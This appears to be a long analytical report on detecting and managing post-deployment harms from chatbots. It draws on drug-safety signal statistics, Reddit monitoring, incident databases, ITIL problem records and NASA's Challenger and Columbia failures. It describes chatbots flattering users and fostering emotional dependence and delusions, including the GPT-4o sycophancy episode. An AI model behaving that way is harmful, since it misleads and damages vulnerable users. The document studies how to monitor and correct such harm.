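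Suppose a public scheme collects reports about chatbots. Of its 1,000 reports about one model, 40 describe delusions, compared with 60 of its 6,000 reports about other models. The shares are 4 per cent and 1 per cent, a ratio of 4. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.7 to 5.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common screening rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and statistical significance on a basic test, and this model easily meets all three conditions.

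The ratio divides by reports, not users, so it doesn't show that the model is four times as dangerous. If the model has 100 million users and the others have 100 million between them, the model has 0.4 delusion reports per million users and the others have 0.6. The model's users report delusions less often than other people do, and the ratio is high only because the model's users rarely report anything else.

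The ratio can also move when nobody's health has changed. If a faulty update made the model write bad code and 1,000 programmers complained, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2. If a newspaper ran a story about delusions and the model, reports from worried relatives might raise it. If every chatbot flattered its users equally, all the ratios would be close to 1, however much harm the flattery did. A ratio of 4 is a good reason to read the 40 reports and find out how many people use the model, but it can't replace either step.

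### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

For example, patients can voluntarily report to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), while manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. In 2021 doctors began publishing accounts of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people recently vaccinated against COVID-19, including one account of only seven adolescents. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration added a warning to its information sheets for the two mRNA vaccines. The vaccines stayed in use, and later analyses of reports confirmed that the risk was concentrated in young men.

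Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, asked how early investigators could have identified that group from the reports. Their method flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the people vaccinated, where the investigator chooses β. If young men were 10 per cent of the people vaccinated and β were 2, the method would flag them once the evidence showed that they accounted for more than 20 per cent of myocarditis reports.

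Because reports arrive one at a time, investigators want to check after each one. Dai and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a set level however often investigators check. One version works like a series of bets. The investigator starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from a young man. Each report from a young man multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If a fifth of reports come from young men, the money shouldn't grow on average. If half do, it grows by about 20 per cent per report and passes £290 after roughly 31 reports.

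The figure of £290 comes from the number of groups. Dai and colleagues tested 29 combinations of age and sex and accepted a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any of them, and 29 divided by 0.1 is 290. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £290 is at most one in 290. (The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.)

Three versions of the test were run on the real VAERS reports in order of arrival. With β at 2, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to stand out in every version, after 34, 61 and 69 reports. Those counts were reached on 22 February, 23 March and 28 March 2021, about three to four months before the warning. The fastest version gives only an approximate guarantee against false alarms. With β at 3, the dates ran from 30 March to 20 April.

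These dates are optimistic. Dai and colleagues knew in advance to look for myocarditis, whereas somebody in February 2021 would have had to pick it out of all the illnesses in the database. They also had to estimate the size of each group, because the government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both together. They claim only that such a test might have found the problem with less data than researchers eventually used.

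### When some of the reports are wrong

A group may be prominent in the reports because it suffers more harm or because it complains more. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming that no group reports the harm it suffers at more than b times the average rate. A group flagged at β then has a risk of at least β/b times the average. If b is 1.25 and the test flags a group at 1.75, its members experience the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person. If b could be as high as 2, the same flag guarantees a ratio of only 0.875, which is not evidence of extra risk. The value of b can't be calculated from the reports, so someone has to estimate it from other evidence or assume it.

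To see how much misdirected reports matter, they used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants to three large US lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. No reporting scheme existed, so they simulated one in which refused applicants complained in three different patterns. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting test, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

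| Who complains most | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when most complaints came from people a lender might reasonably refuse, the groups the test flagged did face more unjustified refusals. Raising β made the test much slower, and in one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, it hadn't raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and increasing it later, which their method allows without making the test statistically invalid.

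A chatbot company could treat each version of its model as a group. In the PRR example, the model with the ratio of 4 had half of all users but only 40 of the 100 delusion reports, so this test would not flag it. The test does better than the ratio because it compares the number of harms with exposure, meaning how much the model is used. The company has that figure, but the public usually doesn't.

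The test detects only groups that do worse than average, so it would miss flattery that harmed every group equally. A company would still need a control chart of the overall rate to catch that.

### What ChatGPT users posted on Reddit

People also describe their experiences in public without filing a report. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to group the posts by recurring features and a language model to label them. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

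The team then designed PuLSE, a monitor that processes posts in the order people wrote them. It uses the same family of sequential tests as the vaccine study. PuLSE would have detected the growth in emotional posts by October 2024, five months before OpenAI's leaders received the puzzling emails from delighted users.

The study adds May 2024 as an earlier candidate for when GPT-4o's trouble began. The date is uncertain because the analysis could place a turning point only on one of twelve major release dates, so it would have assigned a change that began between releases to one of them. OpenAI also introduced memory in April 2024 and a new voice mode in July, and Dai and colleagues make no formal claim about the cause.

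A rise in emotional posts doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm. About a fifth of the posts solely about therapy described positive effects of ChatGPT, compared with 2 per cent of posts overall. OpenAI would have learned from an alert in October 2024 only that more people were confiding in its chatbot. In drug safety that would count as a signal, and it would have been a good reason to start measuring sycophancy six months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

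Posts also depend on what people think is worth posting. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the forum had 4,898 usable posts, about 700 a day compared with the usual 125. At least 30 per cent of the complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional attachment or support, although a separate study of usage found that companionship and emotional issues made up under 2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues see this gap as some evidence of how much these conversations matter to users. The gap could also arise because attached users are more likely to post, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check.

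### Six phases in the history of a type of harm

Public-health agencies face the same difficulty in an epidemic. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, case counts were late and incomplete, but governments still had to decide what to close. Agencies responded by judging which phase the epidemic was in and matching measures to it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

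1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody was looking.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the technology, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe.
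6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are uncommon and mild, though the danger hasn't gone away.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working. Each phase needs a different response, from early-warning monitoring at the start to audits and mandatory reporting once incidents are common.

These phases differ from those of an incident lifecycle, which describe how a team handles one event over days or weeks. A type of harm may take years to go through the six phases, and hundreds of events may occur within one of them. OpenAI completed its April 2025 rollback in about a day, but the broader problem of flattery by chatbots continued. The fifth phase is particularly useful here because it covers problems that are under control but not over, which is the best outcome a company can realistically expect for some harms. The incident lifecycle has no equivalent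 phase.

### Correcting the counts

Abraham and colleagues make three corrections when working out the phase from an incident database. The first is for reporting delay, which makes recent months look safer than they were because some reports haven't arrived. If a database usually receives 60 per cent of a month's incidents within two months, a count of 12 at that point suggests a total of about 20.

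The second correction is for exposure. If incidents rise from 30 to 45 while the distance driven rises from 10 million miles to 30 million, the rate falls by half, from 3 per million miles to 1.5, even though the count is higher.

The third correction adjusts for media attention, using Google searches as the measure. The model estimates how much of a rise in incidents goes along with a rise in searches and removes that part. This correction is the riskiest of the three because a real increase in harm also makes people search, so the model may remove part of that increase.

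### Driverless cars, with a record to check against

Abraham and colleagues first tried the model on driverless cars, using 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 media reports over 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. The reports arrived 170 days after the incident on average. A few very late reports raise that average considerably, since the curve fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. More than half of the months had no incidents.

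They chose driverless cars because California keeps a better record of them. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. If the model worked, it should have put a given month in the same phase whether it used news stories or the state's collision reports.

It almost never did better than guessing. The two monthly series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be perfect agreement), and shifting one of them by a few months to allow for delay raised it only to 0.20. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. That gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.06. The news-based record put more than half of the months in the first phase, "no evidenced occurrence", although companies had reported at least one collision in every month. (Abraham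 and colleagues count 85 months in this comparison, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover 74.)

The way the database is compiled helps explain the mismatch. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) describe it as a manual collection of news and trade stories, in which one incident may have a single report and another 58. A few people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. A rise in the count can therefore result from greater press interest or from an editor submitting more reports than usual. Richards and colleagues conclude that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, although the database remains useful for studying how companies and lawmakers react to incidents.

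The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that the count reflects the number of cars on the road rather than any loss of safety. They may be right, but the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

### Adding expert judgement

From this test, Abraham and colleagues conclude that their model and all similar ones are inadequate for judging risk. They recommend that a panel of experts decide the phase, using the model's output as one piece of evidence. To show how, they read the incident reports themselves. They set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and a few small trials outside California. This left three events that changed the number of driverless cars on the state's roads: the first incident with a Google (now Waymo)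 car in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The comparison with California's records shows that the model failed on news reports about cars, though one field with 75 incidents is a narrow basis for rejecting every similar model. The test of expert judgement was much easier, because the experts were the paper's own authors and already knew the outcome. No independent panel tried the exercise. They also assumed that companies hardly ever make their cars less safe, so a change in risk must come from a change in mileage, which prevents the panel from discovering a dangerous car. The same assumption would be plainly wrong for chatbots, since OpenAI's April 2025 update made its model worse overnight.

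### Deepfakes, with nothing to check against

The second case was deepfakes, which are images, audio or video faked with AI to look or sound real. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools, giving old bookmarks less weight. This measures developers' interest and leaves out people who used a commercial app.

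After the corrections, the model showed a sharp break in March 2022, a year before the raw count rose sharply. The adjusted level of risk then stayed above its long-run average for all 43 remaining months. This result held when the model's settings changed, but no outside record confirms it. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub in 2023, so they cannot have caused it. An expert panel would be useful for catching such mistakes.

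The label also depended on judgement. The six-phase rules put deepfakes in "endemic and mitigated" after the break, but the authors chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the problem in a lasting way. This reading is sensible, and it matters because the first label suggests that existing controls are working and the second suggests that they aren't.

A government's options after such a finding depend on who controls the technology. Uber immediately suspended its whole programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Nobody can recall a deepfake tool that thousands of anonymous people have already copied. The only measure that clearly seemed to help was TikTok's 2020 policy, which took effect at a single company that distributed many videos. Most chatbots are more like cars than deepfake tools in this respect, because OpenAI or Anthropic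 can withdraw a model from everybody, unless it is one that anyone can download.

### How far chatbots resemble drugs

One of the better tests of whether a drug caused a harm is whether patients who take more of it suffer more. Assessors can't apply this test to chatbots because nobody knows how to measure a dose of chatbot use, whereas each tablet of a drug contains a fixed amount. Counting messages isn't enough, since one person may send 300 about recipes and another 300 about a conspiracy. Distress may also lead people to write more, so a link between message count and harm wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the harm.

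Drugs also keep the same composition, and manufacturers number each batch. A chatbot can change under the same name, as GPT-5 did in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, so reports that give only the name would not distinguish between versions. This is the easiest difference to overcome, because a reporting button inside the chatbot could automatically attach the exact version and its settings. With the user's consent, it could also attach the conversation, which would be a fuller record than drug companies get of what happened to a patient.

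Exposure, the number of people who have used a given model, is harder for outsiders to estimate. A health agency can estimate how many young men have had a vaccine. OpenAI has published its total number of weekly users, but a researcher would need the number for each model and age group to use Dai and colleagues' test.

Publicity distorts drug reports as well, but it may affect chatbot reports more because users and their complaints are on the same platforms. Publicity can also make weak evidence look stronger. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, The Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

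Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that publicity also influences which harms companies fix. In April 2025, funny and alarming examples of ChatGPT's flattery spread quickly on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed that many users had the same complaint. At about the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives with "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks. Magazines and newspapers covered those accounts, but OpenAI took no action at the time comparable to its response to the flattery. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were also much harder to fix, so publicity can explain only part of the difference.

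The biggest difference is legal power. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* addresses mainly companies that hold a marketing authorisation, the licence to sell a drug. A regulator can suspend that licence if the evidence about the drug is unfavourable. A chatbot company usually needs no such licence. The AI reporting laws in the EU and California require companies to report certain serious incidents, but they don't create an agency that gathers users' reports and can order a warning label.

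A reporting scheme without those powers can still do some good if someone looks for patterns in the reports. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from them, probably because the system exists to settle individual cases.

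Outside groups have tried to fill the gap for other kinds of software. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked YouTube viewers in 2020 and 2021 to report videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported videos. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. Such projects tend to depend on grants, and several have closed.

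### Reporting schemes in 2026

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme in mainstream use that collects and combines individual reports about an AI system and leads to action. The closest thing for chatbots is the web form of the Human Line Project, the support group that collected the 185 reports of chatbot-related harm. Morrin and colleagues analysed those reports and call the result preliminary signal detection.

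The form asks relatives which platform the person used, with boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, but not which model or version. It asks when the harm happened but leaves a blank space for the answer, and more than half of the reports gave no usable month. Investigators therefore can't work out a reporting ratio for GPT-4o against GPT-5. ChatGPT's large share of the reports may simply reflect how many people use it. The project also has no power to obtain medical records or conversations, so it can't carry out the assessment that would follow a drug safety signal.

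The AI Incident Database also collects reports. Anyone can submit one, but the database is meant for published stories rather than personal accounts. PuLSE's designers say its website updates daily with new Reddit posts. The site covers one forum, whose members are more likely than most people to be young, male, white and well educated.

A chatbot company could run a much better scheme, since it knows how many people use its product and can change it, but it could also ignore the results or keep them secret. An independent body can publish what it finds but can't change the product. Some of these problems could be avoided by dividing the work, with the company building the reporting form into its product and sending a copy of every report, with the model's version and its number of users, to an outside body that looks for signals. The form should also be open to relatives, who may recognise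 a delusion when the user doesn't, and should let them describe a change over several months, because there may be no single conversation that caused it.

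## Managing a lasting problem when an incident cannot be closed

Suppose user reports and control charts both show that a chatbot is encouraging more and more people to rely on it emotionally. The company that makes it has no faulty server to disconnect and no earlier version free of the problem to restore. It could borrow from the processes that IT departments and medical-device makers use for faults that outlast any one incident. But a company that keeps a problem open for years may get used to it.

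### Incidents, problems and known errors

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, separates a disruption from its cause. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) defines an incident as "an unplanned interruption to a service or reduction in the quality of a service" and a problem as the actual or "potential cause" of at least one incident. In ITIL, a known error is a problem that has been analysed but not resolved.

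If an email server crashes every Monday, each crash is an incident, which staff end by restarting the server. The problem is the cause of the crashes. Once an engineer traces them to a memory leak that the supplier won't repair until next year, the problem becomes a known error, and staff restart the server every Sunday night as a workaround. Each incident lasted a few minutes, but the record of the leak stays open for a year.

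These definitions suit AI failures better than the security definitions do. "Reduction in the quality" covers the worse answers that Claude's users received in 2025. "Potential cause" lets a team open a record before anything has gone badly wrong.

Other definitions are stricter. The *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011) required a known error to have a documented root cause and a workaround. Emotional reliance has no single root cause, so under that rule a team could investigate it for years without having a known error. The Government of Ontario defines a problem as one or more incidents with a significant impact and an unknown root cause, so there has to be an incident before there can be a problem.

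ITIL also allows a team to leave a known error unfixed. Mathenge and Hall, in *Problem Management in ITIL 4 and Beyond*, explain that a workaround can become permanent. The team then keeps the record open and reassesses it regularly. Under a Micro Focus software manual, staff may not close a known error while the change meant to fix it is pending. This rule prevents premature closure, but it assumes that some change will eventually end the problem.

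### Corrective and preventive action

Suppose hospitals send a manufacturer twelve complaints in a year about an infusion pump that runs slightly fast. No patient has come to serious harm, and no single complaint looks urgent. Until February 2026, a US regulation told the manufacturer what to do with them. LegalFix's *Corrective and preventive action* reproduces the opening steps and FindLaw's *Corrective and preventive action* the later ones:

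1. Analyse complaints, service records, returned products and other data, using statistics where necessary to detect recurring problems.
2. Investigate the cause.
3. Identify what would correct the problem and prevent it from recurring.
4. Check that this works and doesn't adversely affect the finished device.
5. Make the changes and record them.
6. Inform the people directly responsible for quality.
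7. Submit the information to management for review.

The manufacturer had to document every step. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* says the agency has since adopted ISO 13485, an international standard that also calls for corrective and preventive action.

This process starts with many minor complaints, so it suits diffuse failures. The fourth step would be especially useful to a chatbot company, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can easily damage another. However, the regulation is about products that fail to meet a requirement, so a company with no written requirement on emotional reliance would have nothing to measure its chatbot against.

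Even medical-device companies with decades of practice handle corrective action badly. Chen (2026), a medical-device consultant, counts 279 FDA inspection findings about corrective-action procedures in fiscal 2025 and lists them among the three most common violations. A duty to keep complaint files would be a more modest and reasonable start for chatbots. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* requires these files even from manufacturers whose devices are exempt from most of the quality rules.

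### What replaces each phase

Responders can manage a lasting problem by reducing every user's exposure, whereas they contain an intrusion by isolating the affected machines. Suppose a user who is attached to a companion chatbot receives 300 messages a week from it, and 12 per cent of them, or 36, encourage her to depend on it. If the chatbot stops sending messages she didn't ask for, she might receive 240, of which about 29 encourage dependence. If retraining then halves the share to 6 per cent, about 14 do. Her exposure has dropped by 60 per cent, although the company never identified her. The harm may not fall by the same amount, since nobody knows exactly how it relates to exposure. Some users will also lose messages that did them good.

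Retraining takes the place of eradication, but it only makes a behaviour rarer, whereas deleting malware removes it. The company therefore needs a test that measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It should write the test before it retrains, use long conversations, and keep them out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn to pass the test without changing much elsewhere. About 350 independent conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 12 to 6 per cent in the share that show the behaviour. The company should also check how the new model treats people in distress, because retraining it not to encourage dependence may make it cold.

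Recovery is harder to replace. A better model does little for someone who has spent a year withdrawing from friends, and the company often can't identify the people this has happened to. It can tell all its users plainly what the chatbot was doing, let them export conversations to show a doctor, pay an independent organisation to offer counselling, and answer relatives who write in. The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in February 2026 could involve another person, but only for users who had already named one. None of these steps reverses the harm, and the company would have to follow up with the people who accepted help to learn whether it helped.

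When a team closes an incident, it stops checking for the problem. If the problem is a lasting one, the team should instead set a date to check again, name the person who must do it, and state the remaining failure rate that the company accepts until then.

### A record for rising emotional reliance

A hypothetical company has 20 million weekly users. Its chatbot has a companion mode that remembers personal details and sends messages unprompted. The company opens this record on 1 July.

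| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Weekly users showing signs of reliance rose from 0.10 per cent in January to 0.15 per cent in June. In their conversations, the share of replies encouraging reliance rose from 8 to 12 per cent. Forty-three relatives complained. No single release explains the rise. |
| Owner | The director of user safety, by name, and a named deputy |
| Measure | The share of replies that encourage reliance, in a monthly sample of 2,000 from conversations showing signs of it |
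| Tolerance | 10 per cent from 1 October; 6 per cent from 1 April |
| Temporary acceptance | The board's risk committee accepts 12 per cent until 30 September. If it doesn't renew this, companion mode closes to new users. |
| Interim steps | Stop unprompted messages; remind users to take breaks; publish a notice and a contact for relatives |
| Lasting repair | Retrain the model and pass a new test of 50-turn conversations |
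| Review dates | Monthly by the owner; quarterly by the committee and an outside reviewer |
| Reduced monitoring | After 12 consecutive readings of 3 per cent or less |
| Reopen if | A later reading exceeds 4 per cent, or the share of users showing signs rises steadily |
| Emergency if | A user is in immediate danger, a death or hospital admission appears linked to the chatbot, or a reading exceeds 20 per cent |

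The measured number of people rose from 20,000 to 30,000, but it is unclear when the rise began because January is only the earliest month with data. Unless the company used the same version of its classifier throughout, a change in the classifier could also explain the rise.

The director of user safety owns the record because the head of companion mode has growth targets to meet. The director needs the authority to order the interim steps herself, because otherwise she can only write reports about them.

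The tolerance applies to replies, which the company controls. The record still includes the share of users showing signs of dependence as a second measure, because the replies could improve while more people became dependent for other reasons.

A monthly sample will sometimes exceed the limit by chance, but an occasional false alarm does much less harm than missing a real breach. With 2,000 replies from separate conversations, the sample would exceed 10 per cent about once in 18 months if the true rate were 9 per cent, and in about nine months out of ten if it were 11 per cent.

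The temporary acceptance is needed because the rate is already above the first tolerance when the record opens. If the committee lets the acceptance lapse, companion mode closes to new users only, which limits the problem without suddenly taking the chatbot away from people attached to it.

The 3 per cent target is well below January's 8 per cent, so the company doesn't treat the earliest level it measured as healthy. After a year at the target, the owner can sample quarterly, but she keeps the record. The reopening threshold is 4 per cent, so that an ordinary fluctuation above the target doesn't restart the process.

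Emergencies go straight to the incident team, without waiting for a monthly sample.

### How an open problem becomes normal

A record like this could make a company more comfortable with harm. At each review, the reviewers find that the rate has barely changed, the committee accepts it again, and a figure that alarmed people in July seems ordinary by spring. NASA also kept records of a known problem before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986.

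Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design made no allowance for hot gas eroding them. Erosion appeared on the second flight, in November 1981. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers later calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a properly sealed ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and NASA used this thin margin to justify flying.

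In June 1985, inspectors found that a ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, which required a review of the problem before every flight. He then waived it for all seven flights that followed, the last of which was Challenger. NASA had a separate record for the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger, and it showed no constraint.

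According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that insiders regarded decisions like these waivers, which look reckless in hindsight, as normal because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced them that the shuttle was safe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) calls this the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to accept repeated signs that something is wrong.

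*Changing NASA* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how accepting the first damage set a precedent for accepting the next. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. When the damage became frequent, they took the pattern as a sign that the rocket was behaving as expected. Schedules and budgets left little time or money to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

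The baseline effectively moved with each flight, as it did with each of the chatbot's ten updates. NASA's engineers worked carefully and followed procedure, so having more people approve the same comparison would not have helped.

NASA repeated the pattern with insulating foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off one part of the fuel tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, before a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The two disasters show that a technically skilled organisation can watch a problem for years and still misjudge it, though they can't show how often organisations live with an accepted problem safely.

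Political scientists have described a similar loss of urgency in governments. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and place, shows early signs, and receives varying attention and an inadequate response. They cite AIDS, which killed Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985 and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis.

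Boin and colleagues warn that dealing well with a symptom can make attention fade, so that the underlying threat grows again unnoticed. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 may have had this effect, since it removed the flattery that people were joking about but not the slower harm. In the hypothetical record, stopping unprompted messages might reduce complaints enough for managers to postpone the retraining. Boin and colleagues propose a definition and research questions but don't test how often this happens. They also point out that creeping crises give authorities time to act, if they use it.

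### Expiry dates, outside review and publication

An expiry date on a risk acceptance means somebody has to decide again, but it is weak protection on its own. Mulloy's constraint worked much like an expiry date because it came up before every flight, and he waived it every time. The Presidential Commission also found two mistaken entries in the problem record stating that the erosion had been resolved or closed.

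The hypothetical record makes renewal harder. The people who sign don't run the product, and they compare each reading with January's figures. If they do nothing, companion mode closes to new users. The company could also limit renewals to two, after which the committee would have to repair companion mode or close it. These measures are reasonable lessons from NASA's failure, but nobody tested them at NASA.

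Outside review has a mixed record. NASA's internal safety offices depended on the agency for money and authority, so they couldn't run tests that challenged its engineers. An external panel was independent but inspected too rarely. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office without that authority, and that budget cuts later reduced the safety workforce again. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no confidence that other corrective actions would make the shuttle safer unless NASA also changed how it managed safety.

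An independent task group then checked NASA's repairs and, according to BTW Media, judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations for returning to flight. Despite that finding, Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam. NASA then paused flights and redesigned the tank again. A chatbot company's reviewer should therefore be able to veto a renewal. The reviewer should also have a separate budget and draw fresh samples of conversations.

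Publication can reach people whom the project team hasn't told. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's flight readiness review, didn't know that Mulloy had imposed and waived launch constraints. Had he known, he might have objected. But knowledge alone isn't enough, as Columbia's last flight showed. Video of the foam strike circulated widely within NASA, yet managers still blocked engineers' attempts to get satellite images of the damage.

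Publishing a company's figures on a lasting problem may be more effective than circulating them internally, because people outside the company have no launch schedule to protect. Publication works best on a fixed timetable. OpenAI published an estimate of emotional reliance in October 2025 but gave no new one in its February update. If it had promised quarterly figures, outsiders would have noticed the missing estimate.

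The case for a reviewer who can refuse a renewal is the strongest of the three, because such a reviewer addresses a weakness NASA showed both before and after the Columbia accident. Publication would help outsiders see whether the reviewer was using that power.

### Opening an incident for every breach

A company can combine a problem record with an incident lifecycle by opening an ordinary incident whenever a reading breaches the tolerance and keeping the problem record open after that incident closes. The 2025 revision of NIST's guide already treats incident response as part of continuing risk management, so a security team could adopt both without much disruption.

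In the example, suppose November's reading arrives on 5 December and is 13 per cent, against a limit of 10. The company opens an incident that day and puts one person in charge. She finds that an update has restarted unprompted messages for anybody who changed phones, and she reverses the update. December's reading is 9 per cent, so she closes the incident in January. The rate is still three times the target, and the problem's owner adds the episode to the problem record.

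The incident therefore has a date, a trigger, a person in charge and an end, and closing it doesn't require anyone to claim that emotional reliance is over. This largely resolves the dilemma that Gomez and colleagues describe, in which a standing condition either triggers a report every week or gets overlooked. The company could block new launches while an incident is open, much as OpenAI promised to do for personality problems.

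The hybrid works less well when the rate stays near the limit. At a true rate of 9.9 per cent, the monthly sample would exceed 10 per cent about five times a year. Staff would soon learn that the next reading was likely to fall below the limit without any repair, and the incidents would become as routine as Mulloy's waivers. A second breach within six months should therefore go to the risk committee, which would have to order a larger repair. The company also must not be able to close an incident by raising the tolerance.

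The company doesn't open an incident for harm that is below the limit or that it doesn't measure. It also can't tell who needs help from the date of a breach. A user who became dependent in early March did so four months before the company opened its record and nine months before its first incident.
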